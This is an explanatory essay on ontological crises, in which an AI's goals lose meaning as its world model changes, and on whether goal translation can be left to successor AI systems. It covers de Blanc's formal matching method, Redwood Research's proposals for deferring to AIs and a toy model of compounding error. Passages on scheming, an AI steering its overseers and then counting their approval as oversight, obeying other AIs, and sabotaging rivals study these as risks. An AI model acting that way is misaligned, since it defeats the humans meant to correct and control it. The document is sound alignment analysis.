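# Whether keeping an AI's goals meaningful as its world model changes can be left to more capable successors

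## World models, goals and handing work to successors

An AI system that acts in the world uses a world model to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. The kinds of things and properties that the model treats as existing, such as rooms and people or atoms and forces, make up its ontology. A goal has to refer to something in the ontology, or the system cannot tell which actions would serve it. A more capable system may come to describe the world in different terms, and a goal stated in the old terms may then refer to nothing, or to the wrong thing. Developers already use AI systems to help build more capable ones and to help align them, which means trying to make them pursue what people intend. Developers must therefore choose whether to solve this problem first or leave it to those systems.

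### A goal without an object

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), the usual reference on this problem, considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The function is defined only over the states listed in the agent's ontology, so U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the first ontology and ℝ is the real numbers. Suppose the agent finds that another ontology, O₁, is more accurate and begins to reason about the states in O₁. U assigns no number to any of them. This is an ontological crisis, in which the agent's goal has no clear definition in the new ontology. The agent cannot plan towards the goal until it resolves the crisis.

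His example is an agent that has been taught classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Classical physics ties temperature to the movement of atoms, so a programmer can write the goal as a condition on how atoms move. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly bounded nor fundamental. Its new ontology may contain no reference to atoms, which would leave the goal with nothing to apply to.

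An agent could also fail less obviously, by recovering something like atoms within quantum theory and carrying the old rule over unchanged, reading temperature off their average energy of motion. But atoms in quantum theory keep vibrating even at absolute zero. By the old rule, a diamond at absolute zero would count as several hundred degrees warmer than that, and no amount of cooling would bring it down to room temperature. Physicists avoid this mistake by defining temperature by how a body's entropy changes with its energy. This definition agrees with the classical rule for an ordinary gas and preserves what people use temperature for, such as predicting which way heat will flow. So a good goal translation (a rewriting of a goal from one ontology so that it applies in another) exists in this case, but someone has to know what the concept was for, because the old formula does not single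 out that translation.

People go through something similar. LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place, has an entry on the term that describes a believer who loses faith in God, finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense, and has to rebuild their preferences. De Blanc thought that studying how humans manage this might help with machines. He also offered an algorithm for simple models, though he called the algorithm ad hoc.

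Designers could try to avoid crises altogether by defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whichever model the agent uses to explain them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, maximises a reward signal in this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for them that an agent may seek to manipulate.

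His agent has a goal that a programmer wrote by hand, over an ontology the programmer could read. The leading systems of 2026 instead get their concepts, and whatever goals they have, from training. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes such AI as grown more than designed. A crisis is harder to notice in these systems because they have no written utility function that an engineer could inspect and find undefined. Pachocki doesn't use the word ontology, but he describes a closely related problem. As machines become smarter, they work on higher-level concepts in situations increasingly far from their training, and they can fail to generalise from the values that training taught them.

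### Error and deception

An agent can be badly wrong about the world without having an ontological crisis. If a faulty thermometer shows 25 degrees in a room that is at 20, the agent will cool the room and miss its target, but the target still has a meaning, and a better thermometer would fix the error. De Blanc distinguishes an agent's doubt about which state the world is in, given a model, from its doubt about which model is correct. Ordinary errors are of the first kind. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its model, and further measurement does not resolve it. An agent could know everything that quantum physics allows it to know about the room and still have no answer to what an instruction about atoms now requires.

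The line is not perfectly sharp. De Blanc suggests removing it by giving the agent one large model, assigning utilities to only some of the model's states, and letting the agent generalise to the rest. This would change the form of the problem, but the agent would still need some basis for choosing one generalisation over another.

Deliberate deception is a separate problem. A scheming AI, which pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own, may have a goal that is well defined in its current ontology but isn't the one people wanted. An honest agent can come out of an ontological crisis with a bad translation of its goal and sincerely report that it is keeping the temperature steady. These cases may be hard to tell apart from outside, and according to the LessWrong entry, changes of ontology could go undetected until they go wrong. Even a lie detector that reliably exposed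 scheming would miss the honest agent's error, because the agent believes its own report.

### Delegation

A successor is a more capable AI system that an earlier one helps to build or becomes through further training. Delegation means handing alignment research and related decisions to AI systems. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes delegation in detail, calling it deference. In this account, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing other serious risks, and making strategic decisions.

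Delegation is full when people no longer check or decide any of this. Redwood Research adds that in the full case people also lack control, meaning they would be in trouble if the AI were badly misaligned. Delegation is partial when people keep some of the work or some of the checks. They might leave research to the AI systems and keep strategy, or let the systems act freely only on certain tasks. Trust and control can each vary by degrees, so a developer can delegate to almost any degree.

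Developers plan on delegation because of speed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, describes two feedback loops in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a 2025 talk at Anthropic. In one, AI labour accelerates capabilities, and in the other it improves safety. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop, or restrain it, at every stage, and Carlsmith treats automated alignment research as a key factor in whether it can. Redwood Research roughly estimates that the first systems fit for delegation might run more than thirty times faster than people. At that speed, a project that waits for humans to do or verify each step would fall far behind one that doesn't.

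People can hand over the labour without handing over the decisions. Carlsmith notes that people need not hand off alignment work until they can no longer contribute meaningfully to its safety or quality, which may be some time after AI systems match the best human researchers.

### What the laboratories have stated

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. For now, people at the company set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI also admits that it does not know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

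Pachocki, writing on the same day, calls building this researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" the company's first priority. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how trained systems generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, some of the theory behind goal translation may have to come from successors.

In April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic asked whether language models, which already contribute to developing their successors, could help to align themselves. By June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it was delegating a growing share of AI development, with its model Claude writing more than 80% of the code it merged in May. That essay also describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors. What would happen to alignment in that future is among the things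 Anthropic is least certain about. The models might discover solutions that people have not, or be wise enough to halt. Or the rare misalignments of present models might compound from one successor to the next.

The pace has not slowed since. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted the stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

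Anthropic and OpenAI both reject full delegation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* that the company thinks it would probably be unsafe to let Claude develop successive frontier models on its own, without people who meaningfully supervise or understand the work. He calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but adds that people may not be able to trust its work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the laboratories to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI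 takeover* reports that both men strongly disagree with a gradual handover of control.

These are statements of intent, and competition may weaken them. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by Dean Ball that OpenAI published as its author's own view, describes a widespread expectation that machines will end human primacy, which people voice quietly, if at all. Ball's proposed mechanism is market competition, which gives managers a powerful incentive to step back where human involvement only slows the business down. AI laboratories face the same pressure. Redwood Research expects human cognitive labour to become uncompetitive soon after delegation starts to work well, so a company could move from partial to full delegation through many small concessions without ever announcing a plan to do so.

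The kind of work handed to AI also matters. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running alignment experiments, conceptual research into what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments suit current AI best. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), for instance, concerns failures that people had already built benchmarks for. Goal translation is mostly conceptual research, because someone has to settle what counts as a correct translation before anyone can score one in an experiment. Neither OpenAI's September publications nor Anthropic's June essay names goal translation as a task for the automated researcher.

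### What "leave it to successors" can mean

The phrase covers three different tasks, and a system could succeed at one and fail at another.

The system that people first trust with the work will itself change. Redwood Research wants that system to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human labour, while it reflects and learns more about its situation. If that learning brings a new ontology, the system's goals have to remain meaningful in it. This could go wrong even with only one system, for example if de Blanc's temperature-keeper discovered quantum physics while doing its work.

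Alternatively, the delegate may have to build a successor whose goals survive changes in its world model. The delegate's own concepts can stay the same, but it may only partly understand those of the more capable successor. It could work case by case, without a theory that covers the generation after next. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AI systems makes the next more aligned, wiser and more competent. Each generation would pass on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept and support correction by the people responsible for it, and the systems would clarify its edge cases over time.

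Finding a general method of goal translation, one that works for any later change of ontology, is more ambitious. Redwood expects that scalable strategies for keeping successors trustworthy exist, though staying safe until someone finds them might take substantial effort. If the delegate's own goals have already gone wrong when it finds the method, it will use the method to preserve the wrong goals. People who delegate only partially have some protection, since they can limit what the delegate learns or go back to an earlier version. Under full delegation, the delegate's own goals must stay intact, whatever else it is supposed to achieve.

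All three tasks require both an ability and a disposition, and a system can have one without the other. A more capable system will generally be better at translating a goal. It understands the new ontology, can reconstruct the old one, and has a better model of the people who gave the instruction, so it can work out what they wanted from a steady temperature. But greater capability does not necessarily dispose it to act on that translation. A system that training has rewarded for thermometer readings may know exactly what people meant and still pursue the readings. A well-meaning system can also fail if it lacks the physics or the philosophical skill to find the right translation.

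Redwood Research similarly distinguishes a system's capability profile from its "broad alignment", meaning that the system faithfully pursues people's interests even on open-ended, conceptually difficult tasks whose results they cannot check. Goal translation is such a task. It may also need what Pachocki calls value alignment (generalising sensibly from principles when instructions are unclear or conflict) as well as goal alignment (trying to accomplish the goal one has been set), because after a change of ontology the literal instruction may no longer determine what the system should do.

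Researchers hold two main views on who should solve the problem. Some argue that people must solve it before they delegate alignment work, because they cannot rely on a system to repair its successors' goals if its own goals might not survive a change of ontology. Others argue that people need only a first system that is trustworthy and about as capable as the best human experts, which can then solve the problem for its successors with far more labour than people could supply.

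## The arguments for and against leaving the problem to successors

People who would leave goal translation to successors do not claim to know how to translate a goal. They rely on an argument that Redwood Research makes about alignment in general. Applied to goal translation, it has four premises:

1. The first delegate is about as capable as the best human experts, and shares enough of people's concepts to understand what they meant by a goal.
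2. The delegate is corrigible, so people can correct it where it has misunderstood them.
3. Each successor is only a little more capable than the system that builds it, and its ontology differs only a little from its builder's.
4. Each generation repairs more error in its successor's goals than it introduces.

If all four hold, people can explain the goal to a system whose concepts they understand, that system can restate it for a slightly more capable one, and so on. The goal could then survive a very large change of ontology through many small translations, without anyone having a general theory of how to translate. Redwood itself argues for near-human capability, corrigibility and repair between generations. The claims about concepts and ontologies are added here because the argument needs them to cover this problem.

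### The Basin of Good Deference

In Redwood's "Basin of Good Deference", each generation of AI improves the next, so small flaws are corrected much as a ball in a bowl rolls back towards the bottom after a small push. None of the systems can be allowed to take over or cause a catastrophe along the way. The idea extends the older one of a basin of corrigibility, in which an AI that is corrigible enough helps people to make it more corrigible. Redwood also requires wisdom and competence, because a well-meaning system could still make a disastrous choice, such as scaling up its successors' capabilities too fast for alignment to keep up.

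The first delegate therefore doesn't have to be perfect, though Redwood thinks developers would probably have to do a "pretty decent job" to get it into the basin. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but does not claim to know how it works or how hard it is to reach. If there is no such basin, people could still hand over other work, but not the work of making later delegation go well, which includes translating goals for successors.

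### Starting near human level

Redwood advises deferring only to systems slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, its implementation, and strategy, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder to oversee on any given task. People would also have a somewhat better chance of recovering from a mistake if they had trusted a weaker system, although Redwood does not put much hope in that.

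Redwood mostly dismisses speed as a reason to prefer a smarter delegate. Even if the smarter system could work 500 times faster than people and the weaker one only 20 times faster, people would still need at least a few months to work out how to make delegation safe, so the smarter system would only shorten a stage that was already short. The weaker system could also spend effectively a very long time considering whether to hand over to something more capable.

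Starting with a near-human system should also help with goal translation, because a system that learned mostly from human writing and reasons about as well as an expert has probably had little occasion to form concepts that no human has. How long this lasts as capability grows depends on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. This is the claim that many different minds modelling the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts would have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the ontology of even a very strong AI. The essay assigns a probability of about 10–20% to the contrary view, which it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment.

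A commenter on the same essay expects noticeable overlap between AI and human ontologies on the "purely predictive aspects of the natural world". Temperature would fall within that overlap, but consent and harm may not, because people use these concepts far more to decide what to do than to predict what will happen. Research on natural latents (hidden variables that different models of the same system should recover) tries to establish when two minds must share a concept, though sharing a concept would not guarantee that they share a goal.

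Redwood itself points out a weakness in the premise of small steps. Delegation might require systems that learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a system could train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and could become very superhuman in less than a month. Redwood guesses that delegates won't need this ability, but is not confident, and has no particular solution if they do. In that case, the delegate's ontology might change a great deal before people had checked any translations.

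Developers may not be free to choose small steps either. Redwood notes that when a project has dangerous rivals, it might sometimes reduce overall risk by pushing capabilities past the level at which anyone can be confident that the AI is aligned. A delegate that took this advice would, for good reasons, be building a successor it did not fully understand.

### The cost of staying in the basin

Redwood calls the extra effort that safety needs at each step the "deference-goodness tax". The tax is the research effort needed to keep systems of a given capability in the basin, relative to the effort needed to reach that capability. It could be negligible if someone has already found methods that keep working as systems improve. It could also be enormous, with ten times as much effort going into staying in the basin as into capabilities. Redwood expects the tax to fall eventually, partly because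 AI systems should make thinking plentiful, and it thinks safety work gains more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work does.

The tax is lead time, the margin a project has before a rival's AI or some other outside danger forces it to act. Staying in the basin through a rapid burst of self-improvement might take, say, three months of it. The delegates could gain more time by coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them, or by persuading governments to change policy. Redwood thinks that with a good start they would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

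The question mark is Redwood's own, and the figure is a judgement that Redwood doesn't support with a calculation. The figure also depends on the good start. If developers had an even chance of achieving a good start, and failure was certain without one, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

Goal translation could easily be neglected under this kind of time pressure. Redwood warns that the quality of delegation may be easier to improve than to measure, so the delegates would not necessarily know how much effort to put into it. A system with a mistranslated goal could still write good code and run good experiments, so a delegate with a one-month lead might reasonably work on problems it could see instead.

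The estimate also leaves out scheming. Redwood assumes that developers have handled it separately and that the first delegates aren't schemers, and it assumes the same about other things that would make behavioural tests misleading, such as poisoned training data. That is a fair way to divide the problem, since no one could leave goal translation to a scheming delegate anyway. Redwood's more important assumption here is that the ordinary changes a system meets over time are unlikely, on their own, to make good behavioural tests highly misleading. An honest system that learns better physics and changes its ontology is going through such a change.

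Redwood also guesses that most of the difficulty lies in getting systems that can safely match top experts for about a month, and that extending this to a decade is easier. Anyone who takes ontological crises seriously will find this hard to accept, because a system learns more in a decade than in a month, and learning causes these crises.

### Mistakes that look right to the system that made them

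The case for solving goal translation first is that a system that mistranslates its goal may be unable to detect the mistake. Suppose a delegate adopts a new ontology and carries its goal over badly. It then judges its own plans, and its successors' goals, by the mistranslated goal. If it checks the translation against that same goal, it will find nothing wrong. Greater capability makes it better at building successors that share the mistaken goal. People might have noticed the error, but they may no longer understand the concepts in which the delegate now states the goal. On this view, people need a tested method of translation before they delegate, while they can still judge the results.

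Stuart Armstrong drew attention to errors of this kind in an informal typology in October 2011, which LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* lists as a notable post. In his example, an agent that must maximise pleasure over time discovers relativity. A person travelling at close to the speed of light ages more slowly than people at home, so "over time" becomes ambiguous. An agent that measures time by the clock at home could make each pleasant hour last longer by accelerating happy people to near light speed, while one that uses each traveller's own clock might forbid people to move, because they experience less time when they do.

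Armstrong then asked how bad things could get if a translation failed, and ranked the possibilities:

| What happens in the crisis | Armstrong's remark | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer make sense of the world | Very unlikely | None |
| The goal is complete nonsense, and the AI cannot affect how well it does | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| The goal is complete nonsense, but the AI can still pursue it | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
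| The goal resembles the old one, with a lot of noise added | Difficult to detect | Maximal |
| The goal resembles the old one, with a little noise added | Some precautions may still work | High |

A goal that looks like noise to people would still make perfect sense to the AI. Armstrong considers a badly distorted but recognisable goal worse than a nonsensical one, because people might notice an AI pursuing nonsense. He considers a slightly distorted goal less bad than either, because safety precautions that designers built into it might survive.

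Both sides can find support in these ratings. The highest rating goes to the error that people would find hard to detect, which is the one that those who want the problem solved first fear most. But if each step is small, each crisis might add only a little noise and leave the delegate with enough of its safeguards to repair the damage. The ratings are one person's judgements about an agent with an explicit utility function, and others disputed them at the time. One objection, about the supposedly harmless cases, was that if an AI's main goal stopped giving it any guidance, a subsystem with a narrower job, such as managing memory, might end up directing its behaviour.

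Another early reply called it quite unlikely that designers would write an AI's goal and its world model in the same fixed terms, as Armstrong had pictured. It argued that a realistic system has to extend its values to new situations all the time, long before it reaches an ontological crisis. If this generalisation goes well up to that point, the reply argued, it is overwhelmingly likely to keep going well.

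The systems of 2026 fit this description better than de Blanc's agent does, because they apply their concepts every day to cases that nobody foresaw. A system that has long extended its concepts sensibly has probably learned some of the purpose behind its instructions.

The record can mislead, though, if none of the earlier cases separated the right concept from a wrong one. A system could keep offices, ships and greenhouses at the right temperature for years. The old classical rule and the better definition in terms of entropy give almost the same answer in all of those places, so its successes would not show which one it had learned. The difference would appear only at the extremes, where nobody had tested it. It is plausible that good generalisation will continue through a change of ontology that resembles earlier extensions, but the claim is much weaker for other changes. The early reply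 rested on intuition, but experiments on goal drift (any change over time in what a system pursues) can at least test the claim on small changes.

### Checking the delegate

Supporters of deferral expect a delegate to rely on more than its own opinion of itself. Redwood would let the systems consult people, and in some cases even require them to. It also suggests a robust society of AI systems that watch one another, so that if some drift, others can deal with it. Redwood adds that developers must avoid drift that is highly correlated across the systems.

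Changes of ontology are probably correlated across copies of a model. Copies that study the same evidence will tend to adopt the same new physics and translate their goal into it in the same way, so agreement among a thousand of them could provide little more assurance than the judgment of one. Developers could keep an older copy that has not learned the new physics and use it to check the translation. That copy would still have the original goal and might object to actions that looked wrong in the old terms, but it would struggle to judge a translation into an ontology it does not understand.

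Some changes in an AI's values could also be improvements, which makes checking harder. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to systems whose values shift as they reflect. He would not hand over to a system that wanted to lock in its present values. He would first want strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, preferences that change only for good reasons, and tests on lower-stakes work such as running a company. He would also wait for "immense cognitive superiority" before turning over most decisions, whereas Redwood prefers to start just above the minimum level of capability.

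Redwood wants its delegates to do a narrower task, managing the risks of AI while people keep control of long-run decisions about values. It also wants the delegates to keep their core preferences when they reflect. But under either plan, someone has to distinguish a reasoned change of values from an accidental one. An AI that replaces its ontology may have good reasons to believe the new physics but no good reason for how it translated its goal into the new terms. It could easily report the physics and the translated goal as a single discovery.

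### Aligning a parent and its descendants

Some critics go further and deny that people can hand the problem over before they have solved it. They argue that to delegate safely, people must be able to tell good alignment research from what the critics call "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. People must also align the parent system so that its more powerful descendants stay aligned. The critics regard these two tasks as the core of aligning superintelligence, so anyone who could delegate safely would have finished the hard part. They would say the same about handing the work to capable aliens.

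The objection is especially strong for goal translation. For a parent AI's descendants to stay aligned through every change of ontology, the parent must give them goals that keep their intended meaning when the ontology changes, a property called ontology robustness. People who knew how to build such a parent would apparently already know most of what they hoped to learn from it.

Supporters reply that people don't have to check the research. They can examine an AI delegate's judgement, research taste and ways of forming beliefs. If these are good enough, people can rely on its conclusions, much as patients rely on a surgeon whose work they can't assess. The delegate might also reduce the danger in ways other than alignment research, such as buying time. This reply has some force, but people can judge surgeons by which patients recover. Redwood accepts that tests of a delegate would have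 to establish good behaviour on tasks that people could not have checked, and in circumstances too risky to try even once. It expects such tests to provide useful signals for improving the delegate, but not necessarily a high level of assurance.

Supporters can also say that the critics ask too much of the parent. The parent only has to build one good successor that is able and willing to do the same, even if it can't predict what its distant descendants will think. If the first system has this property and each system passes it on to the next, the whole line will have it, as in a proof by mathematical induction. The critics would answer that the core problem is giving the first system this property.

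This narrows the disagreement to whether the property is easier to produce than a general theory of goal translation. Human experience suggests it might be, since physicists found a good translation for temperature without a theory of how to translate concepts. But they had generations to do it, and their needs and brains were much the same as those of the people who had used the old concept. An AI lineage could change its ontology faster, and the minds doing the translating could change along with it.

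Human experts disagree about alignment, so requiring delegates only to match them leaves open which experts they should match. Redwood names four researchers who disagree a huge amount, Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, and thinks a delegate as good at forming beliefs as any of them would probably be adequate. Errors on difficult questions might make the work several times slower without ruining it. Redwood expects evidence to resolve many disagreements and suggests combining several ways of reasoning to cover the rest. Sceptics have pointed out that human experts rarely act on a mixture of their colleagues' views, so a system that learned from them may not do so either. Evidence also seems less likely to settle arguments about goal translation. Two researchers could agree on every fact about relativity and still disagree about whose clock applies to an instruction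 to maximise pleasure over time.

### Staying with familiar methods

The critics expect the methods of building AI to change before superintelligence arrives. They doubt, for example, that a computer the size of a planet would run neural networks like today's or think in strings of human language. They say that alignment research tied to present methods will not carry over. People would therefore need to understand a good deal about what does carry over before they could tell whether a delegate's research will.

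Supporters answer that developers could choose to keep using deep learning, even when another approach would be more competitive, so that present tools still apply. One supporter guesses that using present strategies thoroughly could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Critics think developers are very unlikely to make that choice, and are unsure that scaling up today's methods would lead to superintelligence.

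The choice of methods matters for goal translation because a delegate has to compare its successor's concepts with its own. If both are neural networks of a similar design, the delegate can use the same techniques to inspect them. If the successor is a different kind of machine, the delegate may have to guess at the successor's concepts from its behaviour.

People who worry about a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend much further than its alignment does, grant that it would not happen if all AI systems at all times had basically the same ontology, powers and ways of thinking as their human supervisors, and people re-aligned them continuously. Even then, the alignment technique could fail for other reasons, or people could fail to coordinate. They also call the assumption dubious.

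Their concession also covers less than supporters of deferral need. It applies to systems that share an ontology with people at every step, but under deferral each system has to share one only with the system before it. By the tenth generation, the supervisor is an AI that may have little in common with people, and many small differences between successive systems could add up to a large difference between people and the latest system.

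### Whether corrigibility survives a change of ontology

Supporters of deferral can also appeal to corrigibility. If a delegate translates its goal badly, people can tell it so, and it will accept the correction. Much current alignment work seems to rely on the assumption, often unstated, that people will stay in charge of how a system updates its goals and beliefs. But corrigibility is itself defined using concepts, "correction" and "the people responsible", and a change of ontology could affect these too.

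Redwood wants its delegates to remain corrigible to a group of humans, or to a structure that humans ultimately run, such as part of the US government. The delegates would accept modification and shutdown through an official channel. What this means is roughly clear today, but it could become unclear if the officials come to rely on AI advisers for every decision, or if some of them continue as software copies of their own brains. A system that keeps learning might also conclude that what people mean by "human" includes some artificial minds. It could then take instructions from another AI while sincerely believing that it was obeying the people responsible for it.

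People have not settled these boundaries themselves. They disagree about whether humanity would be extinct if everyone uploaded their mind to a computer or altered their genes beyond recognition. They have never needed an answer in ordinary life, so a delegate can learn little about the boundaries from how people already use the word.

"Correction" may be harder still to define. A person corrects a system by forming their own judgement and acting on it. A very capable system may model people well enough to predict how each sentence it writes will affect their decisions. Its ontology may have no obvious line between informing people and steering them. If it counts all of its influence as information, it could lead its overseers to approve what it had already planned, and then record their approval as successful oversight.

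Developers might try to tie corrigibility to something physical, such as a stop command that only the holder of a particular cryptographic key can send. A system could recognise the key whatever its ontology, which would make a simple shutdown more reliable. But the key is only a proxy for the people meant to control the system. Someone could steal it, or the system could persuade the holders not to use it. De Blanc rejected a goal defined over an agent's raw inputs because it had the same weakness.

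Corrigibility has an advantage over other goals because a corrigible system can help people correct its understanding of corrigibility. If a successor is unsure whether a software copy of an official counts as the official, it can ask. If it has slightly misunderstood "correction", it will probably still listen when people explain the mistake. For this to work, either the successor must notice that it has a question or people must notice that it has gone wrong, and the error must not prevent them from communicating with it.

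People can meet these conditions most easily under partial delegation, when they still read some of the delegate's work and can compare what it does with what they meant. Under full delegation, people may not be watching closely enough to correct even a system that would accept correction. Corrigibility is therefore a good reason to expect that early errors can be fixed, but it gives much less assurance about an error that first appears many generations after people have stopped checking.

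### A toy model of compounding error

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let e(t) be the gap, in generation t, between what the system's goal requires and what people meant by it, on an arbitrary scale where zero means no gap. Each change of ontology adds 0.02 of new error. Each generation also passes on its existing error multiplied by a factor r:

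e(t+1) = r·e(t) + 0.02

If r is below 1, each generation repairs part of the error it inherits. If r is exactly 1, it passes the error on unchanged, and if r is above 1, it makes the error worse. Starting from no error at all, the gap grows as follows:

| r | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

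When r is below 1, the error never exceeds 0.02/(1 − r), however many generations follow. This limit is 0.04 for r = 0.5 and 0.20 for r = 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. The two sides disagree mainly about r. Redwood's basin is a claim that good delegates keep r below 1. Those who want to solve goal translation first doubt that a system can keep r below 1 when it can't see its own mistakes.

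The value of r also determines how much the first delegate's flaws matter. Suppose the delegate starts with an error of 0.20 instead of zero. With r = 0.5, almost none of that error is left after ten generations, which is why Redwood can accept an imperfect start. With r = 1.1, it has grown to about 0.52 by then, on top of the 0.32 that the later generations have produced.

The value of r depends on how much of an inherited error each generation finds and removes. Suppose the error would grow by a fifth each generation if left alone, but each generation first removes a share d of it. Then r = 1.2 × (1 − d), and the delegates must remove more than a sixth of the inherited error each time to keep r below 1. A system as capable as the best human experts may find that easy when it can recognize the error. But if a mistranslation looks correct to every system that inherits it, d is close to zero,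 and more capability will not raise it.

Taking smaller steps doesn't help by itself. If developers halve each step, so that each adds 0.01 to the error, they need twenty generations instead of ten to get as far. With r = 0.5, the error levels off at 0.02 instead of 0.04. With r = 1, it still reaches 0.20. If r stays at 1.1 despite the smaller steps, the error reaches 0.57 instead of 0.32, because more handovers enlarge it.

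In practice r would probably depend on the size of the error, since a system with badly distorted goals is worse at repairing its successor's. Suppose r is 0.5 while the error is below 0.1, and 1.1 when it is 0.1 or above. A delegate that starts with an error of 0.08 is then in the basin, and its line settles at about 0.04, while one that starts at 0.12 is outside the basin, and its successors get steadily worse. A line that starts in the basin can also leave it. If a line has settled at 0.04 and an unusually large change of ontology adds 0.1 instead of 0.02, its error rises to 0.12 and then grows with each generation.

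## Formal methods for translating a goal into a new world model

An AI system can repair its successor's goals only if it can tell a good translation from a bad one. De Blanc proposed a test based entirely on prediction, in which the old and new world models should each be able to replace the other. The test gives the right answer in the one example he published, and that example is small enough to show where the test would go wrong.

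### Matching one model to another

The method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent makes a movement x, and a table Tˣ gives the probability of going from each state to each possible next state. The agent then receives a sensor reading whose probability depends only on the new state, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. De Blanc assumes that the agent keeps the same movements and sensors when its model changes.

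The translation is a map φ: O₁ → O₀ from the new ontology back to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and these probabilities sum to 1. The translated goal, U∘φ, applies φ first and then the old utility function U. If a new state corresponds with 70% probability to an old state worth 1, and otherwise to one worth 0, it scores 0.7. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also argues for matching descriptions of states before trying to match values.

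De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels given to their states. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match each state with its exact counterpart. If they are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a matching. He considers the last requirement the one that matters in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble it and therefore each other.

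To measure the fit, he adds a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The agent can then predict the effect of a movement by translating its new state into the old model, applying the old model's table for that movement, and translating the result back. If the maps are good, this calculation, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, gives nearly the same probabilities as the new model's table, T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. For the sensors, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

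De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly an approximation Q misrepresents a true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree. If an outcome is certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. At one quarter it is 2 bits, and if Q rules the outcome out altogether, it is infinite. For two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise this total:

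Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each sensor term, so the tables don't match in size. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

This total does not include the goal U, so an agent would arrive at the same φ whether its goal was to keep a corridor warm or to protect the people in it.

### Four locations that turn out to be five

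In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and if it moves into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the fit. The search found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even if a quite different map would fit better. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

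| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the corridor match in the old and new models, and the new middle location is about equally likely to be the old second or the old third. The goal "stand at the right end" gave the four old locations scores of (0, 0, 0, 1), which translate into (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the five new ones, so the goal carries over intact.

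This success depends a lot on the agent's sensors. The agent can see the right end in both models, so a map that matched the right end to a middle location would predict the wrong readings. The locations in between all look alike, so the agent can tell them apart only by keeping track of its movements.

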